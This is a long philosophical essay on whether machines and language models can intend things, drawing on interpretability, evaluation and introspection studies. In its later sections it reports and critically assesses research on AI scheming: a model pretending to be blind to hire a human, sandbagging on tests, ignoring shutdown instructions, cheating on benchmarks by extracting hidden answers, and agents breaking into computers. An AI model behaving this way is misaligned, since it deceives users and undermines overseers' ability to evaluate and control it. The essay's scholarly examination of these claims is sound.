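Anderson argues that even if functional theories are right, John would still have to decide how much it matters to thwart the aims of something that can't suffer, when the alternative is to leave 25 people homeless. Anderson expects that we would treat Robby more like a thermostat than a person. We might well, but that would be a reason not to care about Robby's intentions, and it wouldn't show that Robby had none.

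### What each side has to defend

Searle has to defend the premise that form isn't enough for meaning, and show that it applies to a kitchen robot whose symbol for a cup has causes and effects outside the computer. If he appeals to the brain's causal powers, he also has to say which of them matter. Anyone who thinks the robot intends to bring a cup has to argue that causes and effects can determine what a state is about, precisely enough to distinguish a state about medicine from one about solvent. They must also explain why a thermostat doesn't intend to warm the room, or accept that it does.

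Baker's argument depends on how much of a first-person perspective her second premise requires. If every intention requires a concept of oneself, babies and dogs have no intentions either. If a point of view without that concept is enough, then to support her third premise she has to show that machines lack even that, and her 1981 arguments don't show it.

Gunderson and Anderson can avoid that difficulty by appealing to consciousness. They then need the premise that a state could settle a machine on an outcome and guide it there, yet not be an intention because the machine isn't conscious. Hauser has to deny this, and he can't do so just by pointing to more behaviour, because both sides already agree about what the machine does.

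## Whether more computing power could produce intention

Even if a household robot intends nothing today, a much more powerful one might. "More power" can mean at least four changes, which would affect the robot that fetches Ann's cup in different ways.

| Change | What the robot could do | What happens inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster execution of the same program | Find the plan for locked doors in a hundredth of the time | The same steps occur in the same order |
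| More memory | Keep a record of where every cup was last month | New stored items can affect later choices, if the program uses them |
| A larger trained network | Learn tasks that a smaller network can't | Training may produce structure that nobody designed |
| More computation for each decision | Compare fifty routes to the cupboard before moving | The same process runs for longer and may reach a different choice |

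Greater speed alone is the least promising way for more computing power to produce intention. It can affect whether the robot gets through a closing door, but if a program intends nothing when each step takes a minute, it is hard to see why it would intend anything when each step takes a second.

Memory matters because a program that stores nothing can't hold an aim from one day to the next. But memory isn't enough. Block's hypothetical lookup-table machine, which stores a reply for every possible conversation, has more memory than the universe could contain, and there is good reason to doubt that it intends anything. Larger networks and longer computation are more serious candidates for producing intention, because they can change how a system produces its behaviour.

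### Searle on technological progress

In *Can Computers Think?*, Searle says that his argument doesn't depend on any stage of computer technology, and he dismisses program size, speed and parallel processing as irrelevant. A digital computer works by formal steps, so in his view a better one can only simulate a mind better. He thinks the only power that matters is the power to cause a mind, and that a machine would need at least as much of it as the brain has, just as a diesel engine needs at least the output of his petrol engine to drive a car as fast.

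Searle's opponents don't rely on speed either. On the view he attacks, having a mind means running the right program, so even a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills would have a mind if it ran that program. Both sides can therefore agree that running the wrong program faster would not produce a mind, but they disagree about whether there is a right one.

Searle's remark about technology adds no new argument to the Chinese room, which is already meant to show that no program, present or future, is enough for meaning. If the Chinese room fails, for example because a robot's symbols can get their meaning from their causes and effects, it fails whatever the technology. It also can't be used to judge whether one computer is closer to intending something than another, because it applies equally to a pocket calculator and the largest trained network.

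### From babies to machines

Research on infants suggests another argument against relying on power:

1. Babies want things while they can do almost nothing.
2. So wanting doesn't come from capability.
3. So making a machine more capable need not make it want anything.

The first step is well supported, since a newborn sucks eagerly when hungry and turns away when full. The second is true if it means that desire doesn't require skill. But the third step is about skill without desire, so it doesn't follow from the example of babies, who have desire without skill. Even if desire can exist without skill, more skill might still produce it, just as a fire can warm someone who could have been warm without one.

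A pocket calculator is a better example of skill without desire than the baby is. It does long sums faster than any person, and few people suppose that it wants the answers. So the conclusion is true as worded, but the calculator supports it only for one narrow skill. Neither example shows that a much wider range of abilities couldn't bring desire with it.

The argument also confuses a lack of skill with a lack of computing power. A three-week-old can't grasp a rattle because she hasn't learnt to control her arm and can't hold her body steady. Her brain already contains billions of nerve cells, and her desire for milk may depend on a lot of computation. Animals with tiny nervous systems would be better evidence that wanting takes little computation if they clearly had desires, but people disagree about whether they want anything.

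Machines also acquire skills differently from babies. By the time a baby practises reaching, evolution has already given her hunger and perhaps a liking for touch. A network that starts from random settings has neither skills nor aims, and the training that gives it skills also determines which outcomes its behaviour tends towards. Training therefore does for the network what practice does for the baby, and some of what evolution did.

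The evidence about newborns removes one reason to expect machines to acquire desires as they become more capable, but it gives no reason to think they can't.

The clearer signs of intention appear only when infants can remember and do much more than a newborn can. More memory may therefore help turn a desire into an intention, provided the desire is already there.

### Plans that nobody programmed

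People who expect more from computing power can point out that training sometimes organises a network in ways its builders never specified. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such organisation in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

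The network learnt by reinforcement over 250 million moves. It was "model-free", meaning its builders gave it no explicit model of how moves change the board. Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

They tried to read two facts about each square from the network's internal activity. One was the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and the other was the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. For both, "never" was a possible answer. They used a linear probe, a simple calculation trained to extract one sort of information. If *g* is the list of 32 numbers that represents a square in one layer of the network, the probe gives each answer *k* a score (leaving out any constant term):

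score(k) = w_k · g

For each possible answer, a probe multiplies each number in *g* by a learnt weight and adds up the results, then picks the answer with the highest total. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network had apparently computed much of the answer.

When Bush and colleagues combined the answers for all the squares, they typically saw paths leading from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend several of these paths at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples it replaced a short route that wouldn't work with a longer one. These observations come from particular puzzles, and the plans often had flaws, such as a missing step.

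The paths might have been forecasts of the network's own moves that did nothing to produce them, like a man's prediction that he will be late. Bush and colleagues tested this by editing them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short one. They then added the weights for "never" to the activity at squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Adding w_k to *g* always raises the score for *k*:

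w_k · (g + w_k) = w_k · g + |w_k|²

where |w_k|² is the sum of the squared weights. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers made random edits of similar size.

| What they edited | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's planned path | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Same, random edits | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's planned path | 56% | 73% | 81% |
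| Same, random edits | 32% | 31% | 4% |

So the paths weren't just forecasts. Changing them changed what the network did, and usually it still solved the puzzle.

The study also tested giving the network more computation per decision. The network normally runs three rounds of calculation before each move. When Bush and colleagues made it stand still for the first five moves, it gained fifteen extra rounds, and the plans that the probes read predicted its later actions more accurately. They also tested copies of the network saved during the first 50 million moves of training. Extra time reliably helped a copy solve more puzzles only once the probes could read its plans well. Extra computation therefore seems to have improved a planning process that training had already produced, and to have done little before that process existed. The network's size stayed the same in this comparison, so the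 result doesn't show what a larger network would learn.

The plan resembles an intention in one important respect, because it guides what the network does. It is less clear that the plan settles which route the network will take. A network that works out its best route afresh at every move could pass the editing test without being committed to any route. Bush and colleagues renewed their edits to the short route at every step, so their results can't show whether the network would have kept to the long route once the edits stopped. They could test this by stopping the edits after the first move, while turning back was still quicker. A network with some commitment to its plan should sometimes continue along the long route.

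The result leaves open whether a general-purpose agent could learn to plan in any environment, and language models need separate evidence. Still, it seriously challenges the claim that a system can't contain a plan unless a programmer put one there. Searle would still object that the network's paths are only more symbols.

### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the rapid growth in language models' abilities by the length of the tasks the models can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success at each length. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

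In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, at 60 minutes, with a confidence interval from 32 to 106 minutes. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of 16 hours or more. METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

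The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because METR corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026. According to its note on modelling assumptions from that month, the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and affected earlier ones less. That is small compared with a sixteenfold increase. A bigger worry is that METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January set that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

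Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the same report, the length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal adds that the models still fall short of people on work that requires judgement. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that METR's benchmark greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that models can do. He says performance on real work at OpenAI has also improved, but much more slowly.

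A 16-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is, and METR explicitly rejects reading it as the ability to pursue an aim for 16 hours. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. But METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another problem. A model has to persist and change its methods to succeed, so its success is evidence of goal-directed behaviour. METR also runs each model inside a program that supplies tools and manages the steps, which may help to keep the model on course. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether the model has settled on the task or the program keeps returning it to the task.

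In its summary of ability tests on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) says that it does not try to assess the model's alignment properties, which include whether its aims are the ones its developers want. Ability and aims are sometimes hard to separate. METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found that the horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden code that gave away the expected answer.

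Growth in capability doesn't directly measure growth in computing power either. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation, published in November 2026, which found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. So even if a future model had intentions, it wouldn't follow that more computing power had produced them.

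### Having something at stake

Perhaps computers lack intentions because nothing matters to them. The philosopher John Haugeland calls the missing attitude "giving a damn". In the interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (Haugeland and Pagondiotis, 2006), he starts from the point that a state can be about something only if it can be wrong about it. His example is science, where a theory rules out some experimental results, so an experiment can conflict with it. Someone who didn't care about such conflicts couldn't be a scientist. Ordinary responsibility means trying to resolve them, and a deeper responsibility means being prepared to give up the whole theory if that fails.

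Haugeland separates his point about caring from the practical failures of early AI. To translate "The box was in the pen", a program has to infer that the pen is probably a playpen, because most boxes don't fit in a fountain pen. Searching stored facts for the relevant combination quickly becomes impossible, because the number of combinations explodes. In 2006 he called the results of a generation's work on this problem dismal. Language models now handle such sentences easily, but that alone wouldn't answer his point about caring.

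Haugeland also argues that people can choose whether to follow a rule, whereas a computer can't refuse to run its highest-priority program. Somebody might reply that a person who refuses an order on grounds of conscience is just following a higher-priority rule. Haugeland calls this reply "absurd, and even vile", and says that such a person is deciding who to be. This is a powerful description of conscience, but it doesn't show that the decision has no mechanism. If nerve cells produce the refusal, the cells themselves can't refuse to work as nerve cells do.

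Functionalists hold that a state counts as an intention, or as caring, because of what it does in the system. They can agree with Haugeland that caring is necessary and then ask what it involves. If it means noticing when things go wrong, putting effort into fixing them and giving up a plan that can't work, a machine could do all of this, and the Sokoban network already does a little of it. If caring involves something more, Haugeland has to say what. Taking responsibility for one's values can't be necessary for every intention, because a baby who pulls a cloth to get a toy intends to get it but isn't deciding what kind of person to be. Haugeland may accept this, since he presents such responsibility as a condition of a distinctively human sort of intentionality.

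*Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* argues that people once denied that animals had minds because animals can't do mathematics, and that many now deny that machines have minds because machines lack the emotions and senses we share with animals. This should make us suspicious of new requirements for having a mind, but it doesn't refute them, because calculating and wanting may depend on different abilities.

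### A body to keep within limits

A baby can't take responsibility for her values, but she has needs. She gets hungry and cold, and she will die if nobody helps. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, propose giving machines something similar. They complain that people who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals don't ask "whose goals?" Living things have to keep conditions such as temperature within survivable limits, a process called homeostasis. On Man and Damasio's account, feelings are how an organism with a mind experiences the state of its body, and they help regulate its behaviour. A machine with a process like homeostasis might therefore acquire its own motivation.

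Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes Man and Damasio's proposal in detail. A metal robot that people keep charged and repaired has no need to look after itself, so they suggest using soft materials containing sensors. A cut through the robot's skin could then threaten what is inside, and the robot could detect it. Trained networks would connect its internal condition with what it perceives. Man and Damasio hope the robot would then find its own ways to stay intact, and that its basic goals and values would be "organically discovered". The proposal uses computing power, but only in a machine that already has something to regulate.

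Keeping a variable within limits is not enough for wanting. *Homeostasis as a foundation for adaptive and emotional artificial intelligence* describes the homeostat, a device that W. Ross Ashby presented in 1952. When something disturbed it, it adjusted its own settings until it was stable again, but few people would say that it wanted to be stable. Man and Damasio claim only that a machine might acquire a source of motivation "under certain conditions". In a later interview, Science News' *'Feeling & Knowing' explores the origin and evolution of consciousness*, Damasio says that a computer able to regulate itself and sense deviations would be on the way to having feelings, though the example of the homeostat suggests that it might still be far from having them.

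Functionalists reply that needs matter because of their effects. The household robot already has one need, since a low battery sends it to the charger, but the low battery affects very little else. Hunger makes a baby cry, keeps her awake, changes what she attends to and makes milk more rewarding. If a low battery had comparably wide effects on the robot, a functionalist would have a better reason to say that the robot wanted to recharge, whether its body was soft or metal. Even so, a goal of self-preservation would not automatically be the robot's own, because the engineer who built it chose that goal. The robot would have to make the goal its own, as a daughter can with a career her parents planned.

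It is harder to say whether the danger has to be real. Suppose two robots have identical networks and receive identical damage signals, but one has a body that can be destroyed while the other's injuries exist only in software. They would behave the same way. A functionalist who looks only at what happens inside the robots would attribute the same wants to both. Anyone who thinks real vulnerability is essential has to explain what it adds when it makes no difference to anything the robot detects or does.

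## What behaviour and internal evidence show about language models

Unlike a baby, a language model can produce statements of intention, such as "I'll check the figures first." These are weak evidence that it intends anything, because it would be nearly as likely to produce them without an intention as with one. Developers train the model to continue text, most of it written by people, who often write about what they are going to do. A model that continues such text well will produce statements of intention where a person would, whatever is happening inside it. Developers then train it to act as a helpful assistant, and helpful assistants also announce their plans.

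Readers make the problem worse by seeing a mind behind words that resemble what minds produce, much as people see faces in clouds. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call this "linguistic pareidolia" in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. People did this even with ELIZA, an early and very simple chatbot. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the impression soon wears off with ELIZA but survives long conversations with current models. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate over a long conversation, and that a better performance may only strengthen the illusion.

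That answer is fair, but a system that really had intentions would also keep up the impression of having them. People also learn to say "I intend to" from other people, and we believe them because they usually do what they say they will. The next step is therefore to look at what models do.

### Ability and effort

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) compared what models do with what they can do. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", which is narrower than the usual sense. Under this definition, a model can be fully goal-directed and still fail, or do quite well but not count as fully goal-directed because it could have done better.

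The models typed commands to measure and stack three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Every measurement contained a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height, and the researchers told the models that they could measure a block more than once. Averaging nine measurements cuts the typical error to a third.

| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
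|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Find the two tallest blocks and stack them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers | The same, plus building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Do all this without being told the heights | All of the above |

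To find out what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability by itself. For the first task, they asked the model only for a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same sort of errors and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The score compares the model with this builder and with one that chooses at random:

GD = (R_model − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

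R is the average result, here the height of the tower. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, a model making full use of its measuring would average 17.4 cm, and the model actually averages 16.6 cm. Its score is (16.6 − 15)/(17.4 − 15) = 1.6/2.4, or about 0.67. A score of 1 would mean that it used all the ability it had.

The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though even they seemed to fall slightly short when they had to measure blocks first. Every model took fewer measurements when it had to build something afterwards than when it only had to report the height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but went ahead without taking them. The towers it built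 weren't the best it could have made.

Everitt and colleagues found that conversation length didn't explain the drop, although long conversations can make models less accurate. The models usually understood the tasks, but on some tasks every model needed a hint that its first arrangement might not be the best. Another possibility is that training had given the models other goals. If developers reward short answers, measuring each block ten times conflicts with what the model has learnt to do.

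Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it still performed far below its ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about a model. But one toy world is weak evidence for this, and the ranking is now old. Everitt and colleagues couldn't systematically test reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, because these models often made up the replies they were supposed to wait for.

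The score shows how strongly a goal in the instructions directs a model's behaviour, which for these models was often less strongly than their fluent plans would suggest. It doesn't show whether a model has an intention. A model with one could still score low, since people often do a job carelessly even when they intend to do it, and a program without one could get full marks by working out the best move afresh at every step.

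### The lesson of the signing apes

Researchers also look for goals that nobody gave the model. They are especially worried about "scheming", in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers wouldn't want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn that this research is repeating the mistakes of an earlier search for language in apes. They all worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, so they had no professional reason to play down the risk.

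In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a chimpanzee called Washoe to use 132 signs. When she saw a swan for the first time, she signed "water bird", and many people took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. Nobody had worked out how often such a pair of signs would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it. Nim's most famous sentence began "Give orange me give eat orange me eat orange". He had apparently learnt to keep signing until the food came. (This is poor evidence of grammar, but it is rather good evidence that he wanted an orange.)

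Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the work on scheming. A researcher suggested the website TaskRabbit and did the browsing in the test behind a much-repeated story, in which GPT-4 decides to hire a person there to solve a puzzle meant to keep out computers, and pretends to be blind. In a study of models that deliberately underperform on tests, the researchers had trained or instructed the models to do so, so the results may show only that models follow instructions. In other studies, researchers order a model to finish its task no matter what and also to shut down, and sometimes it doesn't shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating these tests with a harmless conflict, such as an instruction to recommend one dessert and information that another is better. If models waver just as much over desserts, their wavering over shutdown is weak evidence of a wish to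 stay switched on.

They also object to language that assumes a mind, such as one group of researchers' conclusion that models "know" when someone is evaluating them. The researchers' evidence was that models can tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary conversations. But a network can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Similarly, Baker's amnesiac millionaire can read all about J. Johnson without realising that he is Johnson.

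Their most general objection is that a model can play many characters. An actor who plays a gangster threatens people on stage, and we don't infer that he would do it at home. The comparison is a good reason not to generalise from one invented scenario to another, but a less convincing reason to deny that the model intends anything during the scenario. The actor knows the gun is a prop and stops when the play ends, whereas a model connected to a real email account will send a real threat while playing its part. If some state settles the model on sending the threat and guides it to do so, that state exists even if we call the behaviour a role. But the state might disappear when the instructions change, and an intention that lasts only as long as a prompt would be an intention only in a weak sense.

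*Lessons from a Chimp* replies to several objections. One is that models, unlike chimpanzees, are improving fast, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that the comparison fails there. Another is that scheming would be so dangerous that people should accept weaker evidence of it. They answer that how bad something would be has no bearing on whether it is happening. This is right about what to believe, but people can reasonably take precautions against things they don't believe are happening, as they do when they install smoke alarms. A third objection is that models' written reasoning plainly shows them scheming. Summerfield and colleagues reply that this reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. In one study, researchers gave models hints about the right answers. Models often switched to the hinted answer, but their reasoning mentioned relying on the hint only 20 to 30 per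 cent of the time.

This matters outside the laboratory because investigators of incidents in 2026 attributed motives to AI agents based on the agents' records. An investigator who concludes that an agent broke into a computer in order to read a file may mean only that its actions led towards the file and would have been different if the file had been elsewhere. Records can support this quite well, but rerunning the agent after giving it the file would be a better test, since an agent that wanted only the file should then leave the computer alone. The investigator may also mean that the agent had settled on getting the file. A line of written reasoning such as "I need that file" seems to show this, but it has the same weakness as "I intend to". It is better evidence if changing the line changes what the agent does next.

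### A map and a plan inside a model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent's behaviour and internal activity together. Mario Giulianelli, who co-wrote *Lessons from a Chimp*, led the study. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. It received a maze as text, with one symbol per square, and chose one step at a time towards a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to full of walls.

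On open grids, every step the model took lay on a shortest path, but in the most maze-like grids only two thirds did. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. So the model wasn't relying on a habit such as drifting to the bottom right, and its behaviour showed one of the usual signs of a goal. But behaviour alone can't show whether it took wrong turns because it pursued the goal only weakly or because it had misread the maze.

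Arghal and colleagues therefore tried to reconstruct the model's representation of the maze from its internal activity, by training probes to predict what was in each square. A linear probe, the simple kind that worked on the Sokoban-playing network, was right only 39 per cent of the time on 11-by-11 grids. A small neural network was right 76 per cent of the time on the same grids. It marked several neighbouring squares as the goal and often missed walls, but its top prediction for the goal was on average less than two steps from the true position, even in the largest grids.

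The researchers then compared the model's moves with this recovered map. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct if the map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This is a sensible way to separate the two explanations, but any slightly wrong map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. Overall, the moves also fitted the real maze better than the recovered map, by about 87 to 83 per cent, which is odd if the map was guiding them. The researchers attribute this to the map's blur, because they had to choose a single square for the goal. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate squares, though more candidates also give each move more chances to count as correct.

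They also looked for plans. A decoder tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once from its activity at a single moment. After the model had written out its reasoning, the decoder got the first move right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent before the reasoning. For longer stretches, the activity *before* the reasoning was more informative. From it the decoder predicted the first five moves correctly in 7 per cent of cases, whereas guessing at random would succeed in

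0.25⁵ ≈ 0.1 per cent.

However, random guessing is an easy standard to beat. Paths through a grid often continue in one direction, so a decoder that detected only that the goal lay to the right could predict "right" five times and sometimes be correct. The result is good evidence that the model represents roughly where it is going, but weaker evidence that it has worked out a route.

The largest gap is in the evidence about what causes the model's moves. When Bush and colleagues changed the Sokoban network's planned path, the network took the new one. Arghal and colleagues tried something similar, replacing parts of the model's activity with activity from a maze in which the agent or the goal had moved. This changed the model's choice of moves only when they altered every layer at once, either where the model read the maze or just before it produced its move. Altering single layers at the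 positions where the probes had found the map had no effect. Probes can therefore read the map there, but nobody has shown that the model uses that copy of it. Arghal and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and describe the causal link as an open problem.

### Rhymes planned in advance

Rhyming verse gives clearer evidence that a language model's plan affects what it writes. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found activity representing "rabbit" before the second line had begun, although a model that produces one word at a time could have waited until the end of the line to find a rhyme. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they replaced it with activity representing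 "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green", even though this spoiled the rhyme.

The planned word therefore influences the words that come before it. This is more like an intention than a prediction that the line will end in "rabbit", because changing the representation changes those earlier words as well as the ending. The line ending in "green" is especially strong evidence, since nothing in the first line prompted that word. Arghal and colleagues cite this work and several other studies as evidence that language models choose later output before producing what leads up to it.

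The plan covers only one line of verse, though, and the experiment doesn't test whether the model keeps to it when disrupted. Researchers could let the model begin a line about the rabbit and then insert a few words that make "habit" the easier ending. If the model keeps to the plan, it should sometimes continue the line so that it still ends with "rabbit".

### Words placed in a model's mouth

People can usually tell a slip of the tongue from what they meant to say. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tests whether a model can do something similar. The experimenter gives the model a sentence and asks it to reply with the first word that comes to mind. Before the model can answer, he writes an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the conversation as if the model had said it. He then asks whether the model meant to say that word or said it by accident.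 Models typically reply that it was an accident.

They could reach this reply by rereading the sentence and judging that "bread" is an unlikely response. They could also consult what they had been about to say. To separate these possibilities, Lindsey planted a representation of the word. He recorded the model's activity just before it answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted its average activity for other words:

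v_bread = a_bread − average of a over other words

He then added this pattern, at some strength *s*, to the model's activity at points before the forced word:

a_new = a + s × v_bread

When the pattern was present, the model often accepted "bread" as its own and made up a reason for saying it. In one case it offered an explanation and then withdrew it, apparently because the explanation was too strange.

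Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. As a control for disturbing the network, he also planted an unrelated word, which didn't have a similar effect. Neither did planting "bread" *after* the forced word, while the model was processing the question about it. So the pattern has to be present before the word appears, not only when the model answers. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine models he tested, and it depended on planting the pattern slightly over halfway through the network's layers.

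These controls make it likely that the answer depends on an earlier internal state, but it is less clear that this state is an intention. Lindsey suggests that the model may check how likely the word was, given its earlier activity. That activity includes a prediction of the next word, which largely determines what the model says when it writes its own answer. He therefore puts "intentions" in quotation marks. The check would work much like the comparator in theories of the sense of agency, and Zaadnoordijk and her colleagues' objection applies here too. A language model could sort its words into expected and unexpected ones without representing any of them as its own.

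Having a word in mind is also different from intending to say it. Someone playing a game in which she mustn't say "yes" may keep thinking of the word while intending not to say it. Lindsey took his pattern from moments when the model was about to talk about bread, so the pattern might represent either the thought of bread or the intention to mention it. To test this, he could ask a model to think about bread without saying the word, insert the word into its response, and ask whether it meant to say it. A model that consulted its intentions should answer no, while a model that checked only whether the concept of bread had been active would answer yes. Another of his experiments suggests that this test is feasible. When he told models to think about an unrelated word while copying a sentence, they represented the word more strongly than when he told them not to think about it. In some models,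 including Opus 4.1, the representation faded before the last layer and didn't affect the copied sentence.

It is uncertain how much a model can tell about its own states. In a separate test, Lindsey told models that he might plant a thought in them and asked whether they noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the thought in only about 20 per cent of trials. But Anthropic's publicly available models almost never claimed to notice a thought when he hadn't planted one, and planting one didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions. Networks trained only to continue text did much worse, often reporting thoughts that weren't there. They had learnt how people talk about their thoughts, but their reports had little to do with what was happening inside them.

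Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this test on large open models. The models can detect that something is wrong but can't reliably identify what, and they then tend to name a common, concrete word. They seem to be detecting an anomaly rather than observing their own thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that this detection is real, occurring across varied prompts with no false positives. It arises during the later stages of training, and suppressing the model's tendency to refuse requests improves detection by about 50 per cent.

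A general alarm that responds to any planted word can't fully explain the result with forced words, because Lindsey measured the effect of planting the right word against a baseline that allowed for unrelated ones. Even if models turned out to be very bad at describing their intentions, that wouldn't show they had none. People can be wrong about their own intentions, and an infant presumably can't report hers at all.

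### The philosophical dispute

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that no amount of this evidence would show that a language model is a responsible agent. He says that responsibility requires commitment, and that commitment requires two things language models lack. One is intrinsic intentionality, which other philosophers call original intentionality. A system has it when its states mean something to the system itself. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is faulty but isn't mistaken, because the reading means nothing to it. The other is the ability to take an action as one's own, as a person does when she recognises that she has broken a promise she made.

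Keshet supports this by describing how the models work. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and a random draw usually decides which one appears, so running the same prompt again may produce a different answer. He points out that this variation isn't choice, because a random draw doesn't make anyone the author of the result.

Keshet is right about the draw, but the draw alone does not rule out intention. A man who tosses a coin to choose between two roads home still intends to go home. Similarly, if a model has already planned to end a line with "rabbit", chance may change the earlier words without changing the ending. To rule out intention, Keshet has to show that nothing before the draw settles the model on an outcome. The rhyme experiments are some evidence that something does, at least for the length of a line.

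Keshet also argues that training rewards the model only for matching statistical patterns in text, so patterns are all it can learn. But the reward doesn't determine what a network develops to earn it. Arghal and colleagues mention a network that was trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello but developed a representation of the board that affected its predictions. Keshet's description also leaves out the later stages of training, in which developers often reward a model for what its own answers achieve. As for taking actions as one's own, he says a model's output involves no self-reference. Lindsey's results don't refute this, but they show that a model's answer about whether it meant a word can depend on its own earlier state. Keshet would have to explain why this is not even a primitive form of what he requires.

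Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions. Suppose Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window. On their account, her intention decides whether "bat" means the animal or the piece of sports equipment. If she meant the animal and the thing in the window is a cricket bat, what she said is false, even if everyone else assumes she meant the cricket bat. They argue that language models lack the necessary intentions, so their outputs mean nothing. On this view, a model that produces "I intend to help" makes no claim about itself, true or false.

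Even if meaning requires intentions, this argument can't show that language models lack them, because that is one of its premises. Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the premise by pointing to the models' training on text, which gives them no information about the things words refer to. That is less true of models that also learn from images. When a model writes about their example, a bat in a window, researchers could look for internal activity that corresponds to the animal or to the sports equipment, and test whether swapping the two changes what the model writes next. If it does, something inside the model plays at least part of the role that Sita's intention plays for her.

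Others think that a model's words can refer to things without any such help. Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024), along with Cappelen and Dever, for the view that a model may refer by deferring to the people whose language it uses. A student who has never had any contact with Aristotle can still refer to him, because her use of the name depends on other people's. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that deference still depends on someone's intention. If Sita repeats that "a bat" is stuck without knowing which kind, the meaning comes from whatever the first speaker intended. That reply seems to concede that repeated words can have a meaning that the person repeating them didn't supply. But referring by deference wouldn't show that a model has intentions, because its word "cup" could refer to cups through English speakers' use of the word even if the model intended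 nothing.

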